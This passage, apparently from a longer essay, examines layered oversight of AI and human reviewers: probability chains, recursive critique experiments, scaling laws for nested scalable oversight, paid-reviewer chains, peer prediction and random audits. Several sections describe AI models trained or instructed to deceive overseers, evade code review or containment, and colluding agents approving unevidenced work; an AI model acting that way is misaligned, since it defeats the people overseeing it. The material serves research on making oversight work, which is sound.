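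The bottom layer can be more likely to be sound than the top, as in both columns with a doubtful top. The extra confidence comes from *a* and *b*, the reviewers' own tendencies. Atkinson and Peijnenburg make the same point with a line of bacteria. A bacterium has some trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it and 0.04 if not. After enough generations, the probability that a descendant has the trait settles at 0.8, whether the first ancestor had it with probability 0.7 or 0.95. It settles slowly because 0.99 and 0.04 are so far apart. After 25 generations, the two starting points still give 0.77 and 0.84.

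In some chains, the top's influence never fades. If every layer exactly copies its overseer, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the bottom is as sound as the top, however many layers lie between. A strictly obedient hierarchy therefore depends the most on its leaders. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the top also keeps some influence in an endless chain if its links approach exact copying fast enough.

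The formula can also help a developer decide when to stop investigating higher layers. Sextus objected that stopping a chain of reasons anywhere is arbitrary. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that a person can decide beforehand how much error she can accept, and stop once a further reason could not change the answer by more than that. With *a* − *b* at 0.35, even moving from a doubtful top layer to a certainly sound one changes the probability that the fourth layer down is sound by less than one percentage point. A developer who can accept a difference of that size needn't investigate the top any further.

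But the developer has to know *a* and *b*. In the bacteria example, they come from laboratory experiments. To measure *b* in an organisation, somebody would have to find layers with unsound overseers and judge whether those layers were sound. That judgment could also be wrong, so doubt about the top becomes doubt about the values of *a* and *b*. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also consider the case where these values are known only within a range. If *a* is between 0.90 and 0.97 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.7, the probability that the bottom of a very long chain is sound is between 0.80 and 0.96. That spread is several times larger than the 0.02 that doubt about the top contributed in the table.

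The calculation also holds *a* and *b* fixed when something changes at the top. This is reasonable if the top layer only reviews the layer directly below it. It is less reasonable if the top layer also writes the guidelines everyone follows, because a bad rule would then reach the bottom without passing through the layers in between.

### People who review reviews

The figures in these examples are invented, so they cannot show how much people actually gain from another layer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured this gain on exam questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They suspected that judging a review is easier than writing one, just as judging an answer is often easier than producing it. A reviewer of a long proof has to find the steps that matter, but someone reading two reviews of it already has those steps marked and only needs to compare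 the two assessments of them.

The participants were 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom worked full-time labelling data. Each of five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions, taken from Chinese school-leaving, university English and civil service exams. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read two answers and two critiques of them, and again gave their own answer. Two of the tasks had one more level. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level, and the correct answers came from an answer key.

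In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for plain answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the third level of review. In English, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67% over the same stages. The time each person took stayed about the same in mathematics and fell in English.

Each higher level also uses more people. One third-level verdict in mathematics rests on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques. Including the verdict, that is seven pieces of work and about an hour and three-quarters of labour per question. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same effort. In mathematics, a majority of seven plain answers was right 86% of the time, so this vote alone would have achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement from 66% to 94%. Votes among critiques and among critiques of critiques reached 88% and 91%.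 In English, the three votes scored between 57% and 63%, compared with 67% for third-level review.

At the second level, the advantage over voting was even smaller. Critiques of critiques did at least as well on all five tasks as the best vote that used the same effort. The margin was four percentage points in mathematics, less than two in the civil service tasks, and zero or almost zero in Chinese and English reading. Still, the reviewers did more than adopt the majority view. In mathematics, taking the majority among the answers and critiques that a second-level reviewer saw would have given 81%, ten points below what the reviewers achieved.

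Wen and colleagues then used tasks that most of their participants could not have done themselves: harder mathematics questions and an English test for language majors. Two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique, and the same participants reviewed them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that people reached at each level.

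| Level | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Critique | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Critique of critiques | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Third level | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The jump between the top two rows comes mostly from reading a model's work. The 72B model alone answered 63% of the mathematics questions correctly, so the people who reviewed its answers added five or six points. Further levels of review did not consistently raise accuracy. In mathematics with the 72B model, accuracy peaked at 70% and then fell to 66% at the third level. It also fell at that level in two of the other three columns. The exception was English with the 72B model, where the third level had the highest accuracy.

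These changes are all too small to support a conclusion. The fall from 70% to 66% is three questions out of 64. On a test of that length, a score of about 70% has a standard error of nearly six points, so chance could easily produce a fall of this size. The rise in English is only five questions. The experiment gives fair evidence that one round of review helps people judge a model somewhat more capable than they are, but it leaves open whether a second or third round helps.

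Wen and colleagues also had models review their own work, and most gained little or nothing from the extra levels. When a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters received two right answers, its critique was right 98% of the time. When one answer was right and the other wrong, its critique was right 56% of the time, not much better than picking one at random. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer 1% of the time, and two more levels of review left that figure at about 1%. This is an extreme form of the shared misconception, because the same model wrote and reviewed the answers. All these models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, and a stronger reviewer might recover more often, but it would have to be able to reject both answers rather than just choose between them.

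### When each model oversees the next

Another proposal adds layers in order of ability. People or a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the overseer of one stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to put numbers on it. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that is trying to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseen model's score in the game is *g* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

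*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400)).

With equal scores each side wins half the time. At a disadvantage of 400 points, the overseer wins one game in eleven.

A chain of *n* steps works only if every step succeeds, so the probability that it works is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*. Lewis wanted to multiply in this way, and it is correct here because Engels and colleagues assume that nothing good can follow from a failed step, which means that *b*, as defined for human layers, is zero.

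More steps make each gap in ability smaller and each game easier for the overseer to win, but they also add games that could be lost. Suppose the strongest model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. With one step, the overseer is 600 points behind overall and wins 3% of the time. With five steps, each gap is only 200 points, so the overseer wins each game 76% of the time and the whole chain works 25% of the time. With ten steps, the overseer wins each game 85% of the time, but the chain works only 19% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single step is best.

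To study real games, Engels and colleagues had language models play four against each other. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify the one player with a secret role. In debate, a judge decides between two models arguing opposite sides. In a code-review game, the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in a war game, the overseer tries to keep a fictional AI contained. They fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Then they calculated the best number of steps for a given gap.

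At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code review and 9.4% for the war game. The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's rate is the highest, but it is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

In debate, Mafia and the war game, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, and the best number of steps grew with the gap in ability between them. In code review, the opponents gained more, and two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, while one step was best for larger gaps. So a developer cannot choose the number of layers without knowing how both sides improve at the particular task.

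The estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. If they aren't, a real chain could do better or worse than the product. They also instructed the models to work against their overseers. A model without that aim might behave well even under a poor overseer, in which case *b* would be above zero and the product too pessimistic. But the games are simpler than real oversight, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old, so the fitted lines may not hold for current ones.

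A developer would also have to run such a chain again for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. A chain that works 99% of the time, far better than any of their estimates, has about an even chance of failing at least once in 69 runs.

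## Can a chain of checkers work if nobody in it is trusted?

A developer could try to do without a trusted top layer by paying people to be honest. Reviewers would earn rewards for exposing bad work and pay fines when someone exposed theirs, so the scheme would not rely on their integrity. The chain would either continue for as long as people kept accusing one another or form a loop, with the first reviewer checking the last.

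### An endless chain of paid reviewers

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) is the most direct analysis of the endless chain. In its model, a person may commit an offence. In the warfarin case, this could be a rater who approves answers without reading them. A reviewer can investigate him, which takes effort. If he is guilty, her investigation uncovers it with probability λ. She then announces either that she found nothing, which ends the matter, or that he is guilty. If she accuses him, a second reviewer can investigate whether she had evidence. If the second reviewer accuses her of making it up, a third can investigate him, and so on.

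Whoever makes an accusation gets a reward, and the accused pays a fine. Each reviewer can investigate and report honestly, accuse without investigating, investigate and then accuse regardless of what she finds, or skip the investigation and report that she found nothing. A reviewer who finds evidence can also take a bribe from the guilty person to hide it.

The reviewer's reward for exposing a rater must be large enough that he can't bribe her to stay silent. If he faces a fine of $100 and she would earn $80 for exposing him, he will pay up to $100 for her silence and she will accept anything above $80. To prevent the deal, her reward must be at least as large as his fine. It must be larger still if reporting him puts her at risk of a false accusation from the next reviewer.

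But a large reward tempts her to invent accusations, and only the fine for doing so deters her. Suppose the next reviewer investigates honestly half the time and accuses without investigating the other half, and that an honest investigation catches an invented accusation 80% of the time. If she invents one, she pays the fine with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. With a reward of $100, the fine must be at least $111 to make inventing accusations unprofitable. The next reviewer must then earn at least $111 for exposing her, or the two of them will make a deal. Because his larger reward tempts him more, his fine must be at least $123, and the reviewer above him must earn at least that much. At this rate, the reward passes $800 after 20 more layers and $19,000 after 50.

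Rewards would grow more slowly if higher reviewers investigated less often. But if fines are capped, a reviewer who rarely faces an honest investigation does better to accuse blindly. Honest investigation therefore has to stay above some minimum rate, which means rewards must grow by at least a fixed percentage per layer.

Under Strulovici's theorem, no reviewer at any layer investigates honestly if rewards have any upper limit. The theorem assumes that reviewers have no ethical motives, investigations sometimes fail, and neighbours in the chain can make deals. The proof covers arrangements in which rewards are high enough to prevent deals. If rewards are lower, reviewers hide all their real findings, so any public accusation they make is false.

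The developer needs enough money to pay for honest work even at layer 50, which the chain might rarely reach, because dishonesty at one layer spreads to all the layers below. If the developer cannot afford honest work at layer 50, the reviewer there will say the same thing whatever the reviewer at layer 49 has done. The reviewer at layer 49 then has no reason to spend money on an investigation, and neither does the one at layer 48, and so on down to the first. A chain with a fixed end has the same flaw, because nobody can fine the last reviewer for inventing accusations.

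The theorem leaves open what happens in a chain with one honest member. If the third reviewer investigates out of conviction, the second has reason to fear being caught, and rewards need to grow only as far as the third layer. A tree of reviewers with an honest person at its root relies on the same effect. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on ethical behaviour, which in effect means that somebody in the chain has to be trustworthy.

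Also, no one in his main model investigates a reviewer who claims to have found nothing. He sketches a version in which someone investigates every reviewer, and shows that punishments must then grow without limit only if the chance of catching an invented accusation and the chance of catching a reviewer who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than one. If a developer can catch each kind of cheating more than half the time, this version of the result does not apply. Strulovici also says that having several monitors at each level may make collusion harder, although they would then have to agree on a finding.

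### Collusion by threat and by habit

Guilty people can also silence those who might report them by threatening them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse an official who cannot see a monitor's reports but can see whether an investigation follows. If head office investigates after half of all complaints and in only 1% of cases without a complaint, an investigation is fifty times as likely after a complaint, and the official can be fairly sure that somebody complained. If head office also investigates a random 25% of the people nobody has complained about, the ratio falls to two, and threatening to punish the monitor after any investigation becomes much less effective.

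This protection requires head office to investigate many innocent people. It also works only if head office commits to the policy, so head office still has to be trusted. But it does deal with collusion, unlike earlier work on paying monitors, including David Rahman's contract, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out assumes there are no side deals.

AI agents can start colluding without bribes or threats. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that agents checking each other's work over a long period came to approve it without the evidence their rules required.

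### Three guards in a circle

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz described how only three people could avoid the endless chain. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, which closes the circle. Hurwicz said that the circle works if watching people makes them truthful.

That condition assumes most of what is in doubt. Guard 1 has reason to behave if guard 2 would report him, guard 2 has reason to report him if guard 3 is paying attention, and guard 3 has reason to pay attention if guard 1 would otherwise report her. All three may be diligent for these reasons, but if all three are idle, none has a reason to start working.

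Strulovici objects that the circle invites collusion, because each guard has some control over the person who checks him. Guard 1 could steal from the treasure and promise guard 3 a good report if she overlooks guard 2's silence about the theft. The three could then share the proceeds. Strulovici adds that people rarely monitor their own monitors, even indirectly, though accreditation bodies do evaluate one another.

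Hurwicz accepted that any guard in the circle might be honest by conviction, and one such guard would help. If guard 3 can't be bribed, guard 2 risks exposure by ignoring a theft. But guard 1 can still falsely report guard 3, so guard 3's honesty protects the treasure only if somebody believes her over guard 1.

### Paying reviewers for informative agreement

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a more refined way for reviewers to check one another. It pays reviewers according to how their reports compare, so nobody needs to know the right answers. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the method, a reviewer earns more the better their report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If all the reviewers start with the same beliefs about how their reports are related, each does best by being honest as long as the others are.

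Suppose two pharmacists judge whether an AI's answers about drugs are safe, and half of the answers are. A pharmacist who reads carefully is right 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. The developer gives each pharmacist one point whenever their verdicts match. Two careful readers agree 82% of the time, so each averages 0.82 points per answer. If both call every answer safe without reading any, they always agree, and each gets one point per answer.

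A better rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance, estimated from how often each pharmacist gives each verdict on other answers. Careful readers call half the answers safe, so they would agree half the time by chance, and each scores 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If her colleague reads carefully, a pharmacist who guesses scores 0 on average, and one who reports the opposite of what she thinks scores −0.32. If both call everything safe, chance agreement is 1 and each scores 0.

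The pharmacists now do better if both read honestly than if both call everything safe, but calling everything safe is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing her behaviour alone. If one says "safe" every time, the other averages 0 whatever she reports, so reading would be wasted effort.

The pharmacists can score even higher if they both call long answers dangerous and short ones safe. They then always agree. If half the answers are long, chance agreement is 0.5, and each pharmacist scores 0.5 without reading the answers, well above the 0.32 for careful work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects all payment rules that depend only on the reviewers' reports and can be run without knowing beforehand how honest reports would be distributed. For every such rule, there are situations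 in which everyone is better off coordinating on something easy to observe than doing the work. The rule rewards shared information but cannot pick out the information that the developer wants.

It is less clear whether real people find these shortcuts. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### When trusted checks work better alone

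The obvious fix is to have a trusted expert recheck some of the answers. Gao and colleagues show that once a developer has such an expert, adding peer prediction can make matters worse.

In the pharmacists' case, suppose that the effort of reading an answer is equivalent to losing 0.04 points, and that the expert is always right. On the answers that the expert checks, the same rule compares each pharmacist's verdict with the expert's. Careful reading then scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while judging by length scores 0. If the pharmacists receive flat pay for the other answers, the expert has to check only 10% of all answers, because a one-in-ten chance of 0.4 points is enough to make up for the effort of reading. Neither pharmacist's pay depends on what the other does.

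If peer prediction replaces flat pay on the unchecked answers, judging by length earns 0.5 on each of them. Careful reading is then better for the pair only when the expert checks at least 38% of the answers. If both pharmacists already judge by length, the expert must check 60% before either gains by switching to careful reading alone. Peer prediction gives each pharmacist a reason to match her colleague, and the expert's checks must now outweigh it.

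Gao and colleagues show that, under some mild conditions, peer prediction needs at least as large a share of trusted checks to make honest work the group's best arrangement as flat pay needs to make it each reviewer's best choice. This holds for all the peer-prediction methods that they knew of. They assume that the reviewers have a shortcut and may all use it. Reviewers who never coordinate, or who like doing careful work, would need fewer checks. The analysis also treats rewards as free, which suits course grades or points better than wages. The same researchers used the flat-pay version for students' grading of one another's work in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well. This version also puts all the remaining trust in the expert.

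### Peer prediction among language models

Two recent projects apply these ideas to AI, where there may be no expert who can judge the answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three language models judge whether another model's answers were correct. Each judge was scored on how informative its verdicts were about the other judges' verdicts, and adjusted its behaviour to raise that score. The majority verdict was right on 70.7% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method tested.

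The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the models run separately, but models with similar training can make the same errors even when they run separately. Two of the three judges were built on models from the same family, Qwen, and one of those two was the model that wrote the answers.

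A judge that consistently swaps right and wrong also gets the same score as a truthful one, because its verdicts carry just as much information. Chen and colleagues therefore start the judges near a truthful policy and limit how far they can move from it. Even then, a judge counts as truthful if it reports its own opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct. Three models that all wrongly judge ibuprofen safe to take with warfarin would count as truthful, and the method would reward them.

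Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small model, which they call the expert, to score larger ones. To score model A, the expert estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without being given model A's answer and then with it. Model A's score is how much its answer improves the prediction. In one test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Further training on the expert's scores restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size.

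Their basic theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this if the pool of models is large and varied. Both theorems cover a single model that considers deceiving while the rest are honest, and neither covers collusion. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three models had instructions to deceive. When the expert was a 7-billion-parameter model, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher when half the group deceived, and the results were mixed when three of the four did. So a majority of deceivers does not always outscore the honest models, but the theorems do not rule it out.

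The method also worked better in some subjects than in others. Across groups of questions, the correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is discouraging for questions like the one about warfarin, which depend on knowing a fact. The expert in these experiments also got no reward for honesty. Qiu and colleagues relied instead on evidence that weak models tend not to deceive, which in effect made the small expert the trusted top layer.

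### Devices, people of conviction and voters

All these payment schemes face a problem that Hurwicz raised about equilibria in general. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to another move the rules allow, but somebody may gain by breaking the rules. A pharmacist who cannot raise her score by misreporting might still bribe the person who calculates it. The rules therefore need an enforcer, and Hurwicz suggested several candidates.

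One of Hurwicz's answers, which he thought the least important, was to use physical devices. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, so no guard has to be present. A device moves trust to the people who design and maintain it, which can be an improvement, because outsiders can inspect one design more easily than thousands of private decisions. In AI oversight, a tamper-proof log could show that a reviewer never opened the answer she approved, but not whether she understood an answer she did open.

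Hurwicz placed more weight on "intervenors", his word for people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to make others behave. He thought they were perhaps rare but certainly existed, such as judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. Relying on intervenors means having a trusted top layer, which Hurwicz did not deny. He said that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among such people, so whoever chooses them has to recognise intervenors.

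Hurwicz proposed elected office as an answer for people who do not believe in intervenors. If the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can remove the supervisors. Voters need no special virtue to do this, because they suffer when nobody enforces the law. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting that led to arrests. These officials were not elected, but many had higher ambitions, and exposing the corruption advanced their careers.

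Ambition can replace conviction in this way only if the people who decide on promotions, or the public behind them, reward honesty. Elections involve so many people that it would be hard to bribe or threaten them all, which is an advantage over three guards in a circle. But elections depend on an honest vote, which Hurwicz assumed, and on voters noticing when officials fail them. People often notice when an official demands a bribe, but a patient on warfarin who starts to bleed may never connect the bleeding with a chatbot's advice about a sore knee.

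## Random audits by a small trusted layer

Even if a chain of checkers needs at least one trustworthy person, that person doesn't have to check everything. In the pharmacists' case, an expert who rechecked one answer in ten made it worthwhile to read every answer carefully, because nobody knew which ones she would choose. A small trusted layer can therefore influence far more work than it examines, provided that people fear the consequences of failing an audit.

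### How often to check and how much to fine

Suppose a rater gains *g* by shirking on a judgment, the developer audits each judgment with probability *p*, and a bad audit costs the rater a penalty *P*. Shirking then costs her *pP* on average, so careful work pays if

*pP* > *g*.

The idea that monitoring and punishment can together control corruption dates back at least to a 1974 article by Gary Becker and George Stigler, according to Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007).

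A rater might spend five minutes, or $2 of her time, reading two chatbot answers carefully. Picking one at random takes half a minute, or 20 cents, so she gains $1.80 by shirking. If the developer audits 5% of her judgments, the penalty must be more than $36 to deter her.

That figure assumes that an audit always exposes a shirker and never penalises a careful rater. But a shirker who picks at random between two answers will be right half the time, and careful raters make mistakes. If auditors mark as wrong a share *d* of shirkers' judgments and a share *f* of careful raters' judgments, the condition becomes *p*(*d* − *f*)*P* > *g*. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 10%, the penalty must exceed $90. At that level, honest mistakes cost a careful rater an average of about 45 cents per judgment, and the developer may have to raise her pay by that much to keep her.

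If the developer audits less to save money, it has to raise the penalty to get the same effect. If it audited only 1% of judgments, the penalty would have to be just over $450. But a rater can usually lose only the pay she is owed and the chance of future work, which limits the penalty and so sets a minimum audit rate.

### Students who grade one another

de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, applied this reasoning to students who grade one another's homework with an online tool called CrowdGrader. Part of each student's mark depended on how well her grades agreed with those of other students who had read the same work. In one class of 83, many students began giving top marks to everything, which let them agree perfectly without reading. By the 13th assignment, 60% of the class was doing this. The students who still graded carefully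 got low marks for accuracy, because they disagreed with the rest.

The simpler of two remedies is the flat scheme, in which the instructor also grades some randomly chosen submissions. If a student has reviewed one of these, the tool compares her grade with the instructor's. Otherwise it still compares her grades with other students'.

To see how much the instructor must grade, suppose that everyone gives a submission the same grade without reading it, and that this grade is σ points from the true one. A student loses α times the square of her distance from whichever grade the tool compares hers with. If *p* is the probability that this is the instructor's grade, following the crowd costs her α*p*σ² on average. Suppose she reads the submission instead and learns its true quality. Her best grade is then a compromise between the truth and the crowd's grade, because the tool may still compare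 her with the crowd. The compromise lowers her expected loss to α*p*(1 − *p*)σ², so she gains α*p*²σ² by reading. If reading costs her *C*, it is worthwhile only when

*p* > √(*C* / ασ²).

The reward for reading is proportional to the square of *p*, so halving the chance of a comparison with the instructor cuts that reward to a quarter.

In an example from de Alfaro and colleagues, grades run from 0 to 10, accuracy in reviewing counts for a quarter of the mark (α = 0.25), and the instructor wants grades to be within one point of the truth (σ = 1). A review takes five minutes, which a student could instead spend improving her own homework by a sixteenth of a point (*C* = 0.0625). With these values, the probability *p* that a student reviews a submission the instructor also grades must be above about 0.5. If each student reviews five submissions, the instructor has to grade at least 13 per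 100 students to reach that probability. Her work grows with the class, so for 10,000 students she would have to grade about 1,300 submissions, which takes 108 hours at five minutes each.

Even 13 is probably too few. The example weighs the time one review takes against the student's whole mark for reviewing, but she has five reviews to do. If she counts all 25 minutes, the formula gives a probability above 1, so no amount of grading by the instructor would be enough unless accuracy counted for more of the mark.

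Comparing students with one another also makes it harder to get honest grading started. If only the comparison with the instructor counted, a probability of 0.25 would be enough in the same example, and the instructor could grade 6 submissions per 100 students instead of 13. This agrees with the earlier finding that peer prediction can increase the number of trusted checks a developer needs. Once most students grade honestly, comparing them with one another helps, because a careless grader will then disagree with her classmates as well as the instructor.

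de Alfaro and colleagues tried the flat scheme in real classes of at least 50 students. Before instructors could add their own grades, 24.3% of reviewers gave top marks to everything they reviewed, across 93 assignments. On 31 later assignments where instructors used the option, the figure was 11.3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the instructors who chose to grade may have differed from the others in ways that also discouraged lazy reviewing. The remaining top marks weren't all deserved either. Instructors who checked top marks came within 10% of them in 73.3% of cases, so the claim that collusion "effectively ceased" seems too strong.

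### A tree with one expert at the top

The second remedy, a tree of reviewers, keeps the instructor's work constant no matter how large the class is. The instructor is at the top, students fill the layers below, and the submissions are at the bottom. For each person directly below them, a reviewer grades one of the same submissions, and the tool evaluates that person by how closely the two grades match. The person below doesn't know which submission they share. Everyone grades homework, so nobody has to learn to review a review.

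Let *K* be the number of people directly below each reviewer, *H* the cost to a reviewer of grading honestly, *D* the cost of grading without reading, and *P* the penalty if the superior catches her. A reviewer with *K* submissions shares one of them with her superior, so cheating on any one of them carries a 1 in *K* chance of being the wrong one to cheat on. She saves *H* − *D* by cheating and risks *P*/*K* on average. Honest grading therefore pays if

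*P* > *K*(*H* − *D*),

which is the basic deterrence condition with an audit probability of 1/*K*.

A developer could organise raters in the same way. Suppose 8,000 raters at the bottom each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers, and each reviewer above them supervises 20 people.

| Layer | People | Judgments by each person | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Upper reviewers | 20 | 20 | 400 |
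| Lower reviewers | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Raters | 8,000 | 20 | 160,000 |

With *H* at $2 and *D* at 20 cents, as before, the penalty must exceed 20 × $1.80 = $36. If the developer pays $3 per judgment, it can collect this by withholding part of the $60 that a rater earns for 20 judgments. But this assumes that the superior catches every cheat on a shared item. After allowing for lucky guesses and honest mistakes, the penalty is again $90. That is more than the rater earns for the whole batch, so the developer would also have to threaten to stop giving her work.

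The expert spends 100 minutes on her 20 judgments. Checking one judgment from each of the 8,000 raters herself would take her 667 hours. The reviewing layers and the expert add only 5.3% to the number of judgments. With one more layer, the tree could hold 160,000 raters and their 3.2 million judgments, and the expert would still make 20.

The argument that everyone will be honest works by induction from the top. The expert judges accurately, by assumption. Each upper reviewer knows that the expert will judge one of his 20 items but not which one, so he does best to judge all 20 as accurately as he can. The lower reviewers then have accurate superiors, so they do best to judge accurately too, and the same then holds for the raters. de Alfaro and colleagues prove that truthful grading is the only equilibrium if people don't mind the effort, and the condition on *P* extends the argument to people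 who would rather avoid it. They report no classroom results for the tree.

The induction cannot start without an honest expert at the top. If the expert gives everything top marks, the people below do best to copy her. Because people in the tree depend heavily on their superiors, doubt about the expert is almost as strong at the bottom as at the top. A careless upper reviewer can mislead 20 lower reviewers and 400 raters. If the expert thinks ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the tree will penalise people who correctly call the combination unsafe.

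The same penalty is enough at every layer of the tree, whereas rewards had to keep growing in a chain without an honest member. This is partly because the expert is never more than a few steps away and partly because the proof leaves out bribes. A rater who knew her superior could pay him to copy her answers. The developer can make such deals harder by assigning people at random and hiding their names from one another.

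### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with grants from a national programme. The projects cost about $8,900 on average. Villages normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken assigned whole subdistricts at random so that audits in nearby villages would not lead officials in the comparison villages to expect one too.

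To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short roads to find out how much material normally disappears when nobody is stealing.

Without the promised audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% with it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% level of statistical significance and shrinks to 4.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis. When smaller works such as culverts are included, the reduction is about nine points in every version. The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from anything the auditors corrected, because the engineers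 measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than the others.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials had more to fear from their neighbours. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. The auditors did not check who had been hired, and Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another.

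Each audit cost $335, and theft fell by about $468 per village. Olken's fuller calculation includes villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes and the value of longer-lasting roads. It gives a net benefit of about $245 per village but depends on more assumptions.

### Re-checking auditors in Gujarat

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed audit system.

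Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent engineers who measured the same factories found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than all the required measurements would have cost, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

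The reform assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

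Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limits. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better firms joining. Factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

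The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the repeated readings, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package. They argue that the parts support one another. An auditor who still depended on the factory for business might file a false report despite the risk of a re-check, and one with a flat fee and no re-checks could take the fee without doing the work or accept a bribe. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy pay had an effect, since reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when that pay began. But everyone in that group got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

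The Gujarat reform has the same structure as the tree. A few engineering colleges, the trusted top layer, checked some of the auditors' work, and the auditors checked the factories. Duflo and colleagues treated the colleges' readings as the truth when they scored the auditors, and no factory in the experiment could hire a college as its own auditor.

### Honest mistakes and rare disasters

Both experiments dealt with dishonesty, and the deterrence condition applies only to people who gain by shirking. A rater who sincerely believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin isn't shirking, so a larger penalty gives her no reason to change her answer. An audit can still correct her, but only if it covers her judgment and the auditor knows better. If the auditor shares her belief, the audit will confirm the mistake.

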